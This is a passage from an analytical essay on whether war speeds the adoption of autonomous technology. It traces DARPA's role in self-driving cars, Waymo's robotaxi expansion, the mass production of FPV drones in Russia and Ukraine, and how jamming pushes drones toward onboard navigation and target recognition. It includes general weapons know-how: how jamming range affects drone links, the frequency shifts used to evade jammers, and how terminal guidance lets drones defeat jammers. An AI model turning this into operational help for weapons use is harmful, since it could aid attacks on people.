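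The Pentagon therefore did not invent the self-driving car. But the European research also had a military link, since Dickmanns taught at the German armed forces' university in Munich. The military's role is clearer in the United States. From 1966 DARPA funded Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. In the 1980s it paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which could drive on and off roads, and for Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles. Carnegie Mellon's later success in the races built on twenty years of this support.

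The two lines of research had somewhat different aims. When Prometheus ended in 1995, carmakers used what they had learned for driver aids such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. Their customers expected to drive, and a system that works 95% of the time is valuable if a driver covers the rest, but it is useless to an army that wants nobody in the truck. DARPA required the vehicles to be empty, which pushed researchers to deal with the last 5%. This is some support for the direction version of the claim, because military needs changed what engineers tried to build. That change may have been DARPA's most important contribution.

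### From the races to Google

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical leader, joined him, as did Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's 2007 car and later became co-chief executive of Waymo. Google first asked them to complete ten 100-mile routes on Californian roads with no human taking over, a goal that resembled a DARPA race.

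Other racers started or joined competing companies. Urmson left Google and co-founded Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. Bryan Salesky, another member of Tartan Racing, co-founded Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed until it closed in 2022. Torc, which entered the 2007 race with Virginia Tech and came third, now belongs to Daimler Truck.

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google when the project began, told the U.S. House hearing in April 2018 that defence investment had "kick-started many of the industries" he had been part of. He said he had received grants from DARPA and the civilian National Science Foundation as a graduate student. Schmidt was leading a Pentagon advisory board that wanted more government spending on AI, so he had a reason to stress this history. For self-driving cars, though, the careers of the people involved support his claim.

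Without DARPA, somebody would probably still have built a driverless car, but likely several years later. The length of the delay is hard to estimate. Cameras, lidars and computers were all getting cheaper for other reasons, and the European results suggest that somebody would have tried again. But a company starting in 2009 without the races would have had no pool of engineers who had already built such a car, and probably no spinning lidar to buy.

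After 2007 private investors paid for nearly all of the development of robotaxis. Ruttan doubted in 2006 that they would wait ten or twenty years for a return, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, has now waited 17. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's, but at that rate the division loses as much in about 18 hours as DARPA spent on all its prizes and team grants from 2005 and 2007. The military funded a cheap but important stage of invention, and private companies have spent far more getting the cars into use.

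### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In September 2026 it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

The company does not publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for 13 metropolitan areas. San Francisco has more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900, Phoenix more than 500, Austin more than 300, and Atlanta and Miami over 200 each. With the smaller fleets in Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston, the total is at least 3,600. Each of the newest areas has a few dozen more.

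California's regulator collects the best figures on trips. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. If Bloomberg's estimates are about right, each car in San Francisco and Los Angeles gave about 24 rides a day, which is regular use rather than a demonstration.

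China has services of similar size. Baidu, the search company, said its Apollo Go taxis were giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, mostly in Chinese cities. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there.

Waymo's growth has been uneven. It stopped using Californian freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its rides in the state between July and September were 3% below the previous quarter. Its cars drove 18% more miles over the same period, but carried no passengers for nearly half of all miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas. Waymo reported 201 collisions, counting any contact however slight. The rate, about six per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

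Robotaxi services are strong evidence against the view that autonomous vehicles need a war to spread. The clearest contrast is with integrated circuits, which at first only the government bought. Robotaxi companies had no such customer. Their early passengers were ordinary people in Phoenix and San Francisco, and military orders did not bring down the price of the cars.

If the test of adoption is regular use at scale, self-driving taxis pass it, with more than a million rides a month in one state. Someone defending the necessity version could reply that a business losing this much money has not really been adopted, because the rides would end if Alphabet stopped funding them. That objection has some merit, and a few thousand taxis are also a tiny share of the cars on American roads. But armies have adopted tanks without making a profit on them, so a lack of profit does not rule out adoption.

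### Griffin's forecast

In 2018 Griffin had predicted the opposite order, with the Army's self-driving vehicles in use before self-driving cars were "on the streets". He thought the Army could use commercial technology sooner because a supply route is simpler than a city. In the Senate transcript, he said that "the core technologies will be the same" and that the Pentagon "absolutely must leverage" what companies were doing. The Army did not have the capability yet, he said, but could get it "fairly easily", and delivering fuel might be "an early win".

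Civilian companies also faced legal obstacles that the Army mostly did not. Bloomberg's *Move over Tesla, Pentagon has lead in race over self-driving vehicles* (2018) pointed out that passenger cars had to meet scores of federal safety requirements, many of which assumed a human driver.

The forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading. If test cars count, it had already failed when Griffin made it, because Waymo had been testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads in Arizona since late 2017. If "on the streets" means a service that ordinary people can use, civilians had one in October 2020, when the Army was still testing its self-driving trucks at US bases.

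The claim still fails if other machines are counted. Military Times reported in 2018 that two Army divisions were about to test the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport, a small vehicle that carries soldiers' gear. But soldiers mostly steer such vehicles by remote control. Ground robots now haul supplies at the front in Ukraine, but people steer most of those remotely too, and the army using them isn't American.

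Griffin seems to have made two mistakes. He treated the absence of pedestrians and road signs as the main thing that makes driving easy. City streets have kerbs, lane markings, a smooth surface and a reliable map, which also make driving easier, and a supply route in a war zone may have none of them. He also underestimated the companies, which had to satisfy regulators and avoid hurting bystanders but had years of funding and could practise on the same streets every day.

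This counts against the idea that an army will lead because it can tolerate more failures, since the Army had the looser rules and still came second. It is weaker evidence against the claim that war speeds up adoption, because the wars that had made the question urgent were ending. The supply casualties that worried Griffin came from Iraq and Afghanistan, and American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. A government with few drivers under attack has much less reason to replace them with unreliable robots.

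However, the US Army did not put driverless supply trucks into regular service during the years of heavy fighting in Iraq either. Roadside bombs threatened its convoys from 2003, and by October 2005 Oshkosh had a truck that could cross 132 miles of desert on its own. War can make an army accept a crude machine, but Oshkosh's truck was probably still not good enough, since it had averaged only about 10 miles per hour on a course chosen by the organisers.

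### The Army's convoys

Oshkosh's truck and Stanford's car finished the same race, so their later development allows a fairly direct comparison of the military and civilian routes. Stanford's team leader went to Google, and the public could hail a driverless car 15 years after the race. The Army's main effort became Leader-Follower, the convoy system it demonstrated at Fort Bliss in 2019.

Keeping soldiers in the first truck is a sensible way to avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is judging where the road is and whether it is safe. It still cuts the crew of a seven-truck convoy from 14 soldiers, two per cab, to two.

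But the remaining soldiers ride in the lead truck, which is the most dangerous place in the convoy. An article in C4ISRNET, a defence technology news outlet, pointed out in September 2023 that the lead truck becomes a valuable target, and that an enemy who disables it could put the whole convoy at risk. The article said the Army had experimented with Leader-Follower "for years", and it was still an experiment more than four years after Fort Bliss. In 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, tried again with the Army and hired three companies to build self-driving kits for the same type of truck.

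### Commercial software comes back to the Army

That C4ISRNET article also makes one of the clearest cases for spin-in, the transfer of civilian technology to the military. It argues that American companies had "leapfrogged" Pentagon-funded projects. Passengers could hail driverless taxis in several cities, while the Army's trucks still had to follow a leader. The article also reports that the Defense Innovation Unit and the Army began a pilot programme in 2022 to use commercial software in the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a planned unmanned vehicle for fighting units.

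The article needs careful reading because of who wrote it. Don Burnette is the founder and chief executive of Kodiak Robotics, which sells self-driving software, and Joe Anderson is a retired general. Kodiak had won a contract worth about $50 million in December 2022 to supply software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, so Burnette was recommending a policy from which his company was already profiting. He had also worked on Google's self-driving project, so his career is part of how the technology moved from the DARPA races to private industry and back to the Army.

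Anyone in San Francisco could see the taxis, so the claim that companies had overtaken the Army's projects does not depend on his word. His other forecasts were more optimistic. The article said developers planned to put the first driverless trucks on the road in 2024, but Aurora began driverless freight runs on a Texas highway in spring 2025. Within weeks, its truck supplier asked it to put an observer back in the cab.

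Burnette and Anderson's least convincing claim is that American highways are as unpredictable as anything Army vehicles face. They dismiss the belief that commercial systems need well-mapped roads as "a common myth in defense circles". But Army engineers plan for routes that have changed since the previous day and for having no communications, and robotaxis rely on both maps and communications. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. That help arrives over a mobile network, which an enemy would try to jam.

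## How did small drones become mass weapons?

Companies sold small drones to hobbyists and photographers for years before any army wanted them in bulk. Driverless cars developed in nearly the opposite order, starting with military money and later finding customers in cities.

Large military drones have a separate, much longer history. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* traces them to pilotless aircraft that Britain and the United States developed in 1917 and 1918, although armed forces first used drones in fairly large numbers in Vietnam. The American Predator flew surveillance missions over Bosnia in 1995, and after engineers fitted it with missiles in 2001, it also carried out strikes in Afghanistan. It had a wingspan of about 15 metres, cost several million dollars and needed a runway. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* counts only three countries with armed drones in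 2010, but more than 40 in 2024.

### A by-product of the smartphone

A quadcopter is a small aircraft with four propellers. It is unstable, so an onboard computer must read its motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjust each motor's speed to keep it level. These sensors were expensive until phone makers began buying them in enormous quantities, along with tiny cameras, satellite-positioning chips and light batteries. Drone makers could then buy similar parts cheaply.

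In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling a quadcopter for about $300 that customers steered with a phone. The Chinese company DJI followed in 2013 with the Phantom, which cost less than $700 and could hold its position by itself. Surveyors, farmers and wedding photographers bought quadcopters like these. Hobbyists also raced lighter quadcopters that they assembled from parts and flew using video goggles. The FPV attack drone descends directly from these racing quadcopters.

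Most camera drones find their position with GPS, which the US military built and still runs. But people buying phones were the early customers who brought the price down, a role the military had played for integrated circuits.

Ukrainian forces began scouting with drones in 2014, when the war in the east of the country started, and were dropping explosives from them by 2015, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from shop-bought quadcopters. Small armed drones therefore existed for almost a decade before factories made them by the million.

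### From Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine

Azerbaijan's 44-day war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020 persuaded many governments that drones could help win a conventional war. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which carry small guided bombs, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. It also flew old, unpiloted biplanes towards the front so that Armenian air defences would fire at them and reveal their own positions. Drones then destroyed many of those defences, as well as tanks and guns, and Azerbaijan published videos of the strikes.

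However, these were purpose-built military drones, used in modest numbers. A TB2 cost about $5 million. Infantry still had to capture the hilltop town of Shusha before Armenia accepted a ceasefire. The war increased demand for military drones but did little to spread cheap quadcopters.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began in a similar way. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks, then became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, both armies mostly used drones to scout and to correct artillery fire.

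Ukraine turned to small drones as weapons because it was short of artillery shells. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that Russia was firing 40,000 to 60,000 artillery rounds a day in 2022, while Ukraine could fire only 5,000 to 7,000. That year Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers started fitting munitions to first-person-view (FPV) racing drones, which could hit a single vehicle or trench without using up scarce shells. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates the arrival of FPVs to 2023, but also describes them as a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition.

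### How many drones each side makes

Nobody publishes audited figures for drone production. Most of the numbers come from presidents, ministers and generals, who want to impress their allies with their own output or alarm them about the enemy's. The figures are also hard to compare, because some cover every type of drone and others only FPVs. Some give planned output or factory capacity, which can be far higher than the number soldiers receive.

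For Ukraine, a government minister gave the 2023 figure, reported in Economichna Pravda's *Ukraine produced over 50,000 FPV drones in December* (2023). The defence minister gave the 2025 figure, reported in ArmyInform's *the Armed Forces of Ukraine will receive 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the 2026 estimate in an interview, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026).

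President Putin gave the first two totals for Russia, in Reuters' *Russia is ramping up drone production to 1.4 million, Putin says* (2024) and the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). The later totals come from Ukraine's military, in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), and from Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026).

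| Year | Country | Drones | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine | about 5,000 | Researcher's figure for output | Molloy |
| 2023 | Ukraine | over 50,000 in December alone | Official claim, FPV output | Economichna Pravda |
| 2023 | Russia | about 140,000 | Official claim, deliveries of all types | Reuters |
| 2024 | Ukraine | about 2.2 million | Institute's estimate, output of all types | OSW |
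| 2024 | Russia | over 1.5 million | Official claim, deliveries of all types | The Kremlin |
| 2025 | Ukraine | 3 million | Official claim, FPV deliveries | ArmyInform |
| 2025 | Russia | about 4 million | Implied by a Ukrainian official claim, FPV output | RBC-Ukraine |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 8 to 9 million | Soldier's estimate, FPV output | RBC-Ukraine |
| 2026 | Russia | 7.3 million | Ukrainian official claim, planned FPV output | Romanenko |

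Some of the official claims are hard to reconcile. Business Insider's *Ukraine says it will produce more than one million drones this year* (2024) quotes another Ukrainian minister as saying the country made 50 times more drones in December 2023 than in all of 2022. Based on Molloy's figure for 2022, that would be 250,000 drones in a month. At least one of the numbers is wrong unless other types of drones outnumbered FPVs by four to one.

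Molloy also says Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, 50% more than the ministry says the army received. That figure may cover all types of drone, since OSW expected total drone output to be about that size and Army Technology (2026) puts the total at four to five million.

The estimate for Ukraine in 2026 is plausible. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the state procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not 370%, and it is in deliveries rather than production. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025, so the same growth over a full year would bring it to nearly 9 million. This is only a rough check, because the multiple covers all drones, not just FPVs. President Zelensky's claim that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year is in the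 same range (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

Russia's total for 2025 is the least certain. Ukrainian intelligence had earlier told the Kyiv Independent that Russia was aiming for 2 million FPVs that year, half of what the General Staff's later statement implies. The Moscow Times (2025) reports a Russian research centre's finding that drone output in May 2025 was 1.6 times the monthly average for 2024. Applied to Putin's total for 2024, this gives about 2.4 million a year, so output would have had to rise steeply after May to reach 4 million. In July 2026 a Russian deputy defence minister said that deliveries had more than doubled since 2025 but gave no number, according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik. Even if the true totals are half those in the table, both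 countries went from thousands or tens of thousands of drones to millions within a few years.

### How Ukraine scaled up

The Ukrainian army could not properly equip its drone units early in the invasion, so charities raised money from the public and volunteers assembled drones in home workshops. OSW notes that scattering the work also made it harder for Russia to bomb. Companies followed, with OSW counting 41 new firms in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. It attributes the growth almost entirely to drones. The industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 and made a profit of 13.8 billion, about $330 million, in 2024.

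The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, values Ukraine's 2025 drone output at $6.3 billion, more than twice the previous year's. It thinks the real total is higher because official statistics miss many purchases by charities and individual units, as well as the drones brigades build for themselves.

Units can also choose what the state buys for them. In mid-2025 the defence ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online platform where brigades order FPVs directly from approved makers. A maker whose drones keep failing can therefore lose customers quickly. But the platform supplied only about 200,000 drones in 2025, while the central agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs. Purchases by units influenced what the industry made, but large state contracts paid for most of its growth, with part of the money coming from foreign governments.

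Fast feedback let makers change their designs while production was growing. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, who estimates that the learning cycle at the front takes six weeks. In 2023, for example, most FPVs used radio bands around 868 and 915 megahertz, which made them fairly easy to jam. By 2025, Molloy reports, they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range. Because an FPV is assembled from standard parts, a workshop can fit a different radio without redesigning the aircraft.

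In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) divide drone development in this war into eight phases over four years. They find that individual units often came up with defences against drones faster than official procurement could respond.

This way of working has left Ukraine's drone forces operating more than 250 models, with different parts, instructions and quality standards. In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates to show that each supplier met technical standards. OSW says the rules slowed deliveries and created openings for corruption, since a firm could not sell without the right documents. Ukraine tried to standardise only after it had expanded, which a civilian aviation regulator would be unlikely to allow.

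The consumer electronics industry remained essential. In 2024 Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 drones weighing up to 7 kilograms from China, 98% of its imports in that class. Chinese factories also supplied motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards for drones that Ukrainians assembled. One Ukrainian company, Vyriy Drone, presented a batch of 1,000 drones made entirely from Ukrainian components in March 2025, but this was a small exception. Ukraine's drone boom is therefore one of the clearest cases of spin-in, because an army at war relied on an industry that had grown by selling to civilians.

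### The war with Iran

Cheap drones have also spread to other wars, though not all of these drones are small. Iran's Shahed-136 carries explosives for hundreds of miles, usually along a route that its crew sets before launch. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in 2022 and now builds its own version. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Russia makes more than 400 long-range drones a day, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*.

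When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched Shaheds at Israel and at Gulf states. American forces used LUCAS, a drone of about $35,000 modelled on the Shahed, in combat for the first time. The Pentagon had sent it to the Middle East about three months earlier, so the United States adopted it more because of the example of Ukraine than because of the fighting with Iran. The Iran war is good evidence that armies now want cheap, expendable drones, but it provides little evidence about the FPV, which flies only a few miles and depends on its pilot.

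### How much do drones matter?

Several estimates attribute most of the casualties in Ukraine to drones. OSW puts drones' share of Russian killed and wounded at 70% to 80%, and Molloy puts it at about 80%. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPVs alone. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that drone pilots made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026).

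Most of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the counting method probably favours drones. A drone films its own attack, whereas nobody may see where a shell lands. Ukraine also rewards filmed strikes with points that units can exchange for equipment, so pilots have a reason to record every hit. A drone that finishes off a vehicle already stopped by a mine may get the credit.

The behaviour of soldiers is harder to exaggerate. Both armies have pulled tanks and artillery back several kilometres from the front. Firsov says that Russian assault groups used to have 30 to 50 men and now have two to four. As a Ukrainian soldier, he is not a neutral source, but CSIS also describes troops advancing cautiously in small units, often on foot. It reports that Russia has used donkeys to carry supplies because vehicles attract drones.

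Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, accepts that drones have transformed the battlefield but thinks their performance has been exaggerated. Neither side has been able to break through the other's defences. He cites the analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones cannot take or hold ground, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, who doubts that lessons from a static front will apply elsewhere. These are good reasons not to call drones decisive. But drones may be helping to cause the stalemate by making it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for an attack, so the stalemate is not evidence that they matter little.

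Greenwood also cites a RUSI study which found that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets in 2024. Many of those that arrived could not destroy an armoured vehicle. According to the same study, small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, a range that Molloy also gives.

Both findings can be true because the drones are cheap. If a drone costs $500 and fails four times in five, each hit costs $2,500 on average, still far less than a guided anti-tank missile. Ukraine's official figures for 2025 also imply many failures. The army received 3 million FPVs and claimed about 820,000 strikes, or one for every 3.7 FPVs, including some by reusable bomber drones. At that rate, the Ukrainian drone forces' estimate of $850 for each target damaged looks too low for FPVs, though it may be right for all drones together.

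Countermeasures have repeatedly made drones less effective. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones that both sides used in 2024. Engineers responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on its target if the radio link fails. Armies are also using more interceptor drones, some costing less than $2,000, to bring down other drones. Better defences can therefore reduce the effect of each attack drone while increasing the total number of drones in use.

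Drones' share of casualties may also be high partly because shells were scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that artillery causes 700 of 1,000 casualties and drones cause 300. If a shell shortage cuts artillery's total to 200 and drones make up the difference, drones' share rises from 30% to 80% even though total casualties stay the same. Ukraine did use FPVs as a substitute for artillery, so some of the increase probably happened this way. OSW thinks drones are unlikely ever to fully replace conventional weapons.

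Still, a shortage of shells cannot explain why Russia wanted so many drones. Russia was firing several times as many shells as Ukraine in 2022, yet its drone deliveries grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2024. Putin said in April 2025 that the army still did not have enough drones.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to use drones. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that around a dozen operators with enough drones can defend several kilometres of front that previously needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. If so, a drone can save manpower even when it needs its own pilot, because the pilot can cover much more ground than a soldier with a rifle. The operators still need others to supply them and occupy the ground.

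### What the war contributed

Small drones became mass weapons mainly because of large, urgent purchases and quick feedback from soldiers. Military research funding mattered much less at first because the basic drone was already on sale, and civilian demand had made it cheap enough for armies to treat as disposable.

Ukrainian soldiers were already dropping explosives from drones in 2015, during a more limited war, but Ukrainian companies made only about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2024 they made about 2.2 million. The hardware did not improve nearly enough in those two years to explain the increase, so this rough before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that a large war speeds up adoption. It also suggests that a smaller war may not be enough.

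War also changed the design of small drones. A good camera drone has sensors to avoid obstacles and can fly itself home. An FPV needs to fly only once, so its makers leave out almost everything that does not help it carry explosives to a target.

Civilians were already using small drones in large numbers, so war isn't necessary for their adoption in general, though it is almost by definition necessary for the adoption of FPVs as weapons. Ukraine was using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, but an army at peace has no enemy to use them on. It can only train with them and store them, and stored drones go out of date quickly when radios and jammers change every few weeks.

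Ukraine's drone makers depend heavily on wartime orders, so peace could hurt them. American aircraft factories had the same dependence during the First World War, and their output collapsed afterward. OSW expects exports to support Ukraine's drone makers once the fighting ends, but this would require foreign armies to buy large numbers of drones when they are not at war themselves.

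## Why does jamming push drones towards autonomy?

A radio-controlled FPV depends on two links to its pilot, one to receive steering commands and one to send back video. Longer-range drones often need satellite positioning as well to follow a route. Russia and Ukraine both jam these signals by broadcasting powerful radio noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Russia uses large jammers to disrupt drones across a wide area and portable ones to protect a valuable target, such as a tank, within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres.

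Portable jammers work well because they are close to the drone when it attacks. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 1,600 (40²) times as strong as the pilot's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds of the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

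Pilots also lose drones when the enemy isn't jamming them. A hill or building can block the signal as the drone descends, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

The pressure towards autonomy comes from fighting an enemy with good jammers, so not every war creates it. By 2022, the United States had not fought such an enemy for a long time. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that it designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements assumed places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little or no jamming, so the X2 kept to fixed frequencies. It did badly against Russian jammers in 2022.

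### What the drone takes over

To counter jamming, Ukrainian developers started working in mid-2023 on an onboard computer that would take over if the pilot's signal failed, according to the defence journalist David Axe (2026) in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*. The computer can take over several tasks, and each lets the drone operate without something that a jammer can disrupt.

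| Task the drone performs itself | What it can do without |
|---|---|
| Holding its course | The command link, for a short stretch |
| Finding its way by camera | Satellite positioning |
| Staying on a target the pilot has chosen | Both radio links, during the final approach |
| Recognising targets | A pilot watching the video |

The simplest form of autonomy is holding a course. VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, has a mode that the pilot switches on when jamming starts. The drone then keeps its height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed area. This gets it past jammers on the way, but the pilot still needs the link back to find a target.

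A drone with camera-based navigation compares the ground below with stored images or maps. Axe notes that American industry pioneered this technique decades ago. Ukraine's long-range drones need it because they must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Skydio's newer drone uses a related method, estimating its own movement from how the view changes. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not capture enough detail from higher up, but Skydio has extended it to 300 metres.

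Terminal guidance lets a drone keep steering towards its target when a jammer next to the target cuts the pilot's link. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test it in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew an FPV drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then steered itself to the car.

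The company's software takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. This brief autonomy is enough to defeat a jammer with a range of 300 metres, because the drone locks on to its target before it enters the jammed area.

Terminal guidance would be useful even without jamming. CSIS reports that signals can arrive two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 30 to 40 metres. The guidance software runs on the drone, so it avoids this delay. But it is less precise. It will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily the weakest part of the armour, so a pilot who still has a link may adjust the drone's course during the descent.

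Target recognition goes further, because the software finds possible targets itself. It detects an object, classifies it (as a truck or a person, for example) and tracks it. CSIS says the distance at which this works has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat.

Much of this technology began in civilian products. Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, previously sold cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. Ukrainian engineers also rely heavily on free, open-source image-recognition software. Jamming gave weapon makers a reason to put the ability to follow a moving object on a cheap drone, but war did not create that ability. This is good evidence for the direction version of the claim.

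### How far each step had spread by late 2026

The first attempt to use guided FPVs widely failed. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that units began using them in large numbers in March 2024 but had lost interest by June. A company had sold cheap kits without training, and soldiers who set them up badly concluded that guidance did not work. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, found guidance most useful when the target was already burning. He said that the software had trouble with trees and could misidentify shiny puddles as vehicles.

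Adoption then recovered. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. In 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, won a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits, more than ten times as many as it had sent before. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex said he had hit what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away, and that this would have been impossible without the software. In July 2026 Auterion began delivering another 50,000 FPVs with terminal guidance, made with the Ukrainian company SkyFall (Auterion, 2026).

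Even 50,000 is only about 0.6% of the 8 to 9 million FPVs that Ukraine may make this year, though many other companies sell similar software. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) that the front line uses more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems. He is counting products, so his figure doesn't show how many drones use them. Terminal guidance is now in regular use, but there is no good evidence that most FPVs have it.

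*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for FPVs and 2026 for the longer-range, fixed-wing drones that Ukraine sends against supply routes. One of these, the Hornet, attacks trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. Axe thinks the extension to fixed-wing drones may be decisive, though it's too early to know whether he is right. The Strategist argues that it will eventually ease some of the burden on Ukraine's front line if Russia has to devote more resources to protecting its supplies.

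Russian drones are also becoming more autonomous. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that Russian operators still choose the target, but the drone increasingly pursues it. The Strategist also cites the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya attack drones recognise targets on board and that Russia already uses them extensively.

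Target recognition is the least reliable step. Tsvok says that software in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, detects about 70% of enemy equipment in drone video, in about 2.2 seconds. A drone has to do the same job on a small, cheap computer, because more computing power adds weight and drains the battery. A distant vehicle may also fill only a few pixels of a cheap camera's picture. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that when units tried the software at the front, it often missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, including tanks in open fields. The enemy can also change how a target looks. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them.

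Recognition software does better than people in some conditions. *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (Axe, 2025) describes Ukrainian drones picking out vehicles in fog, when a pilot may need to come within about 50 feet to see anything. This makes the software a valuable aid to pilots but a poor replacement for them. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reached a similar conclusion in September.

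### Do guided drones hit more often?

Autonomous navigation almost certainly makes drone attacks more successful, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. CSIS reports that it raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software.

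CSIS also says that success becomes three to four times as likely, which fits only the top of the lower range, since a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. The benefit is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30% to 50% of the time without guidance. A rise to 75% would roughly double their success rate.

Manufacturers' figures are even less certain. In 2024 Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that drones using its Skynode S had a hit rate of 100% in early use in Ukraine, compared with 20% to 40% under manual control, according to The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*. The Defense Post (2024) reported that the company put the rate for the same product at up to 90%. The range for manual control is plausible because it matches the RUSI study that Greenwood cites. The 100% rate probably means that Auterion had counted only a few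 attacks.

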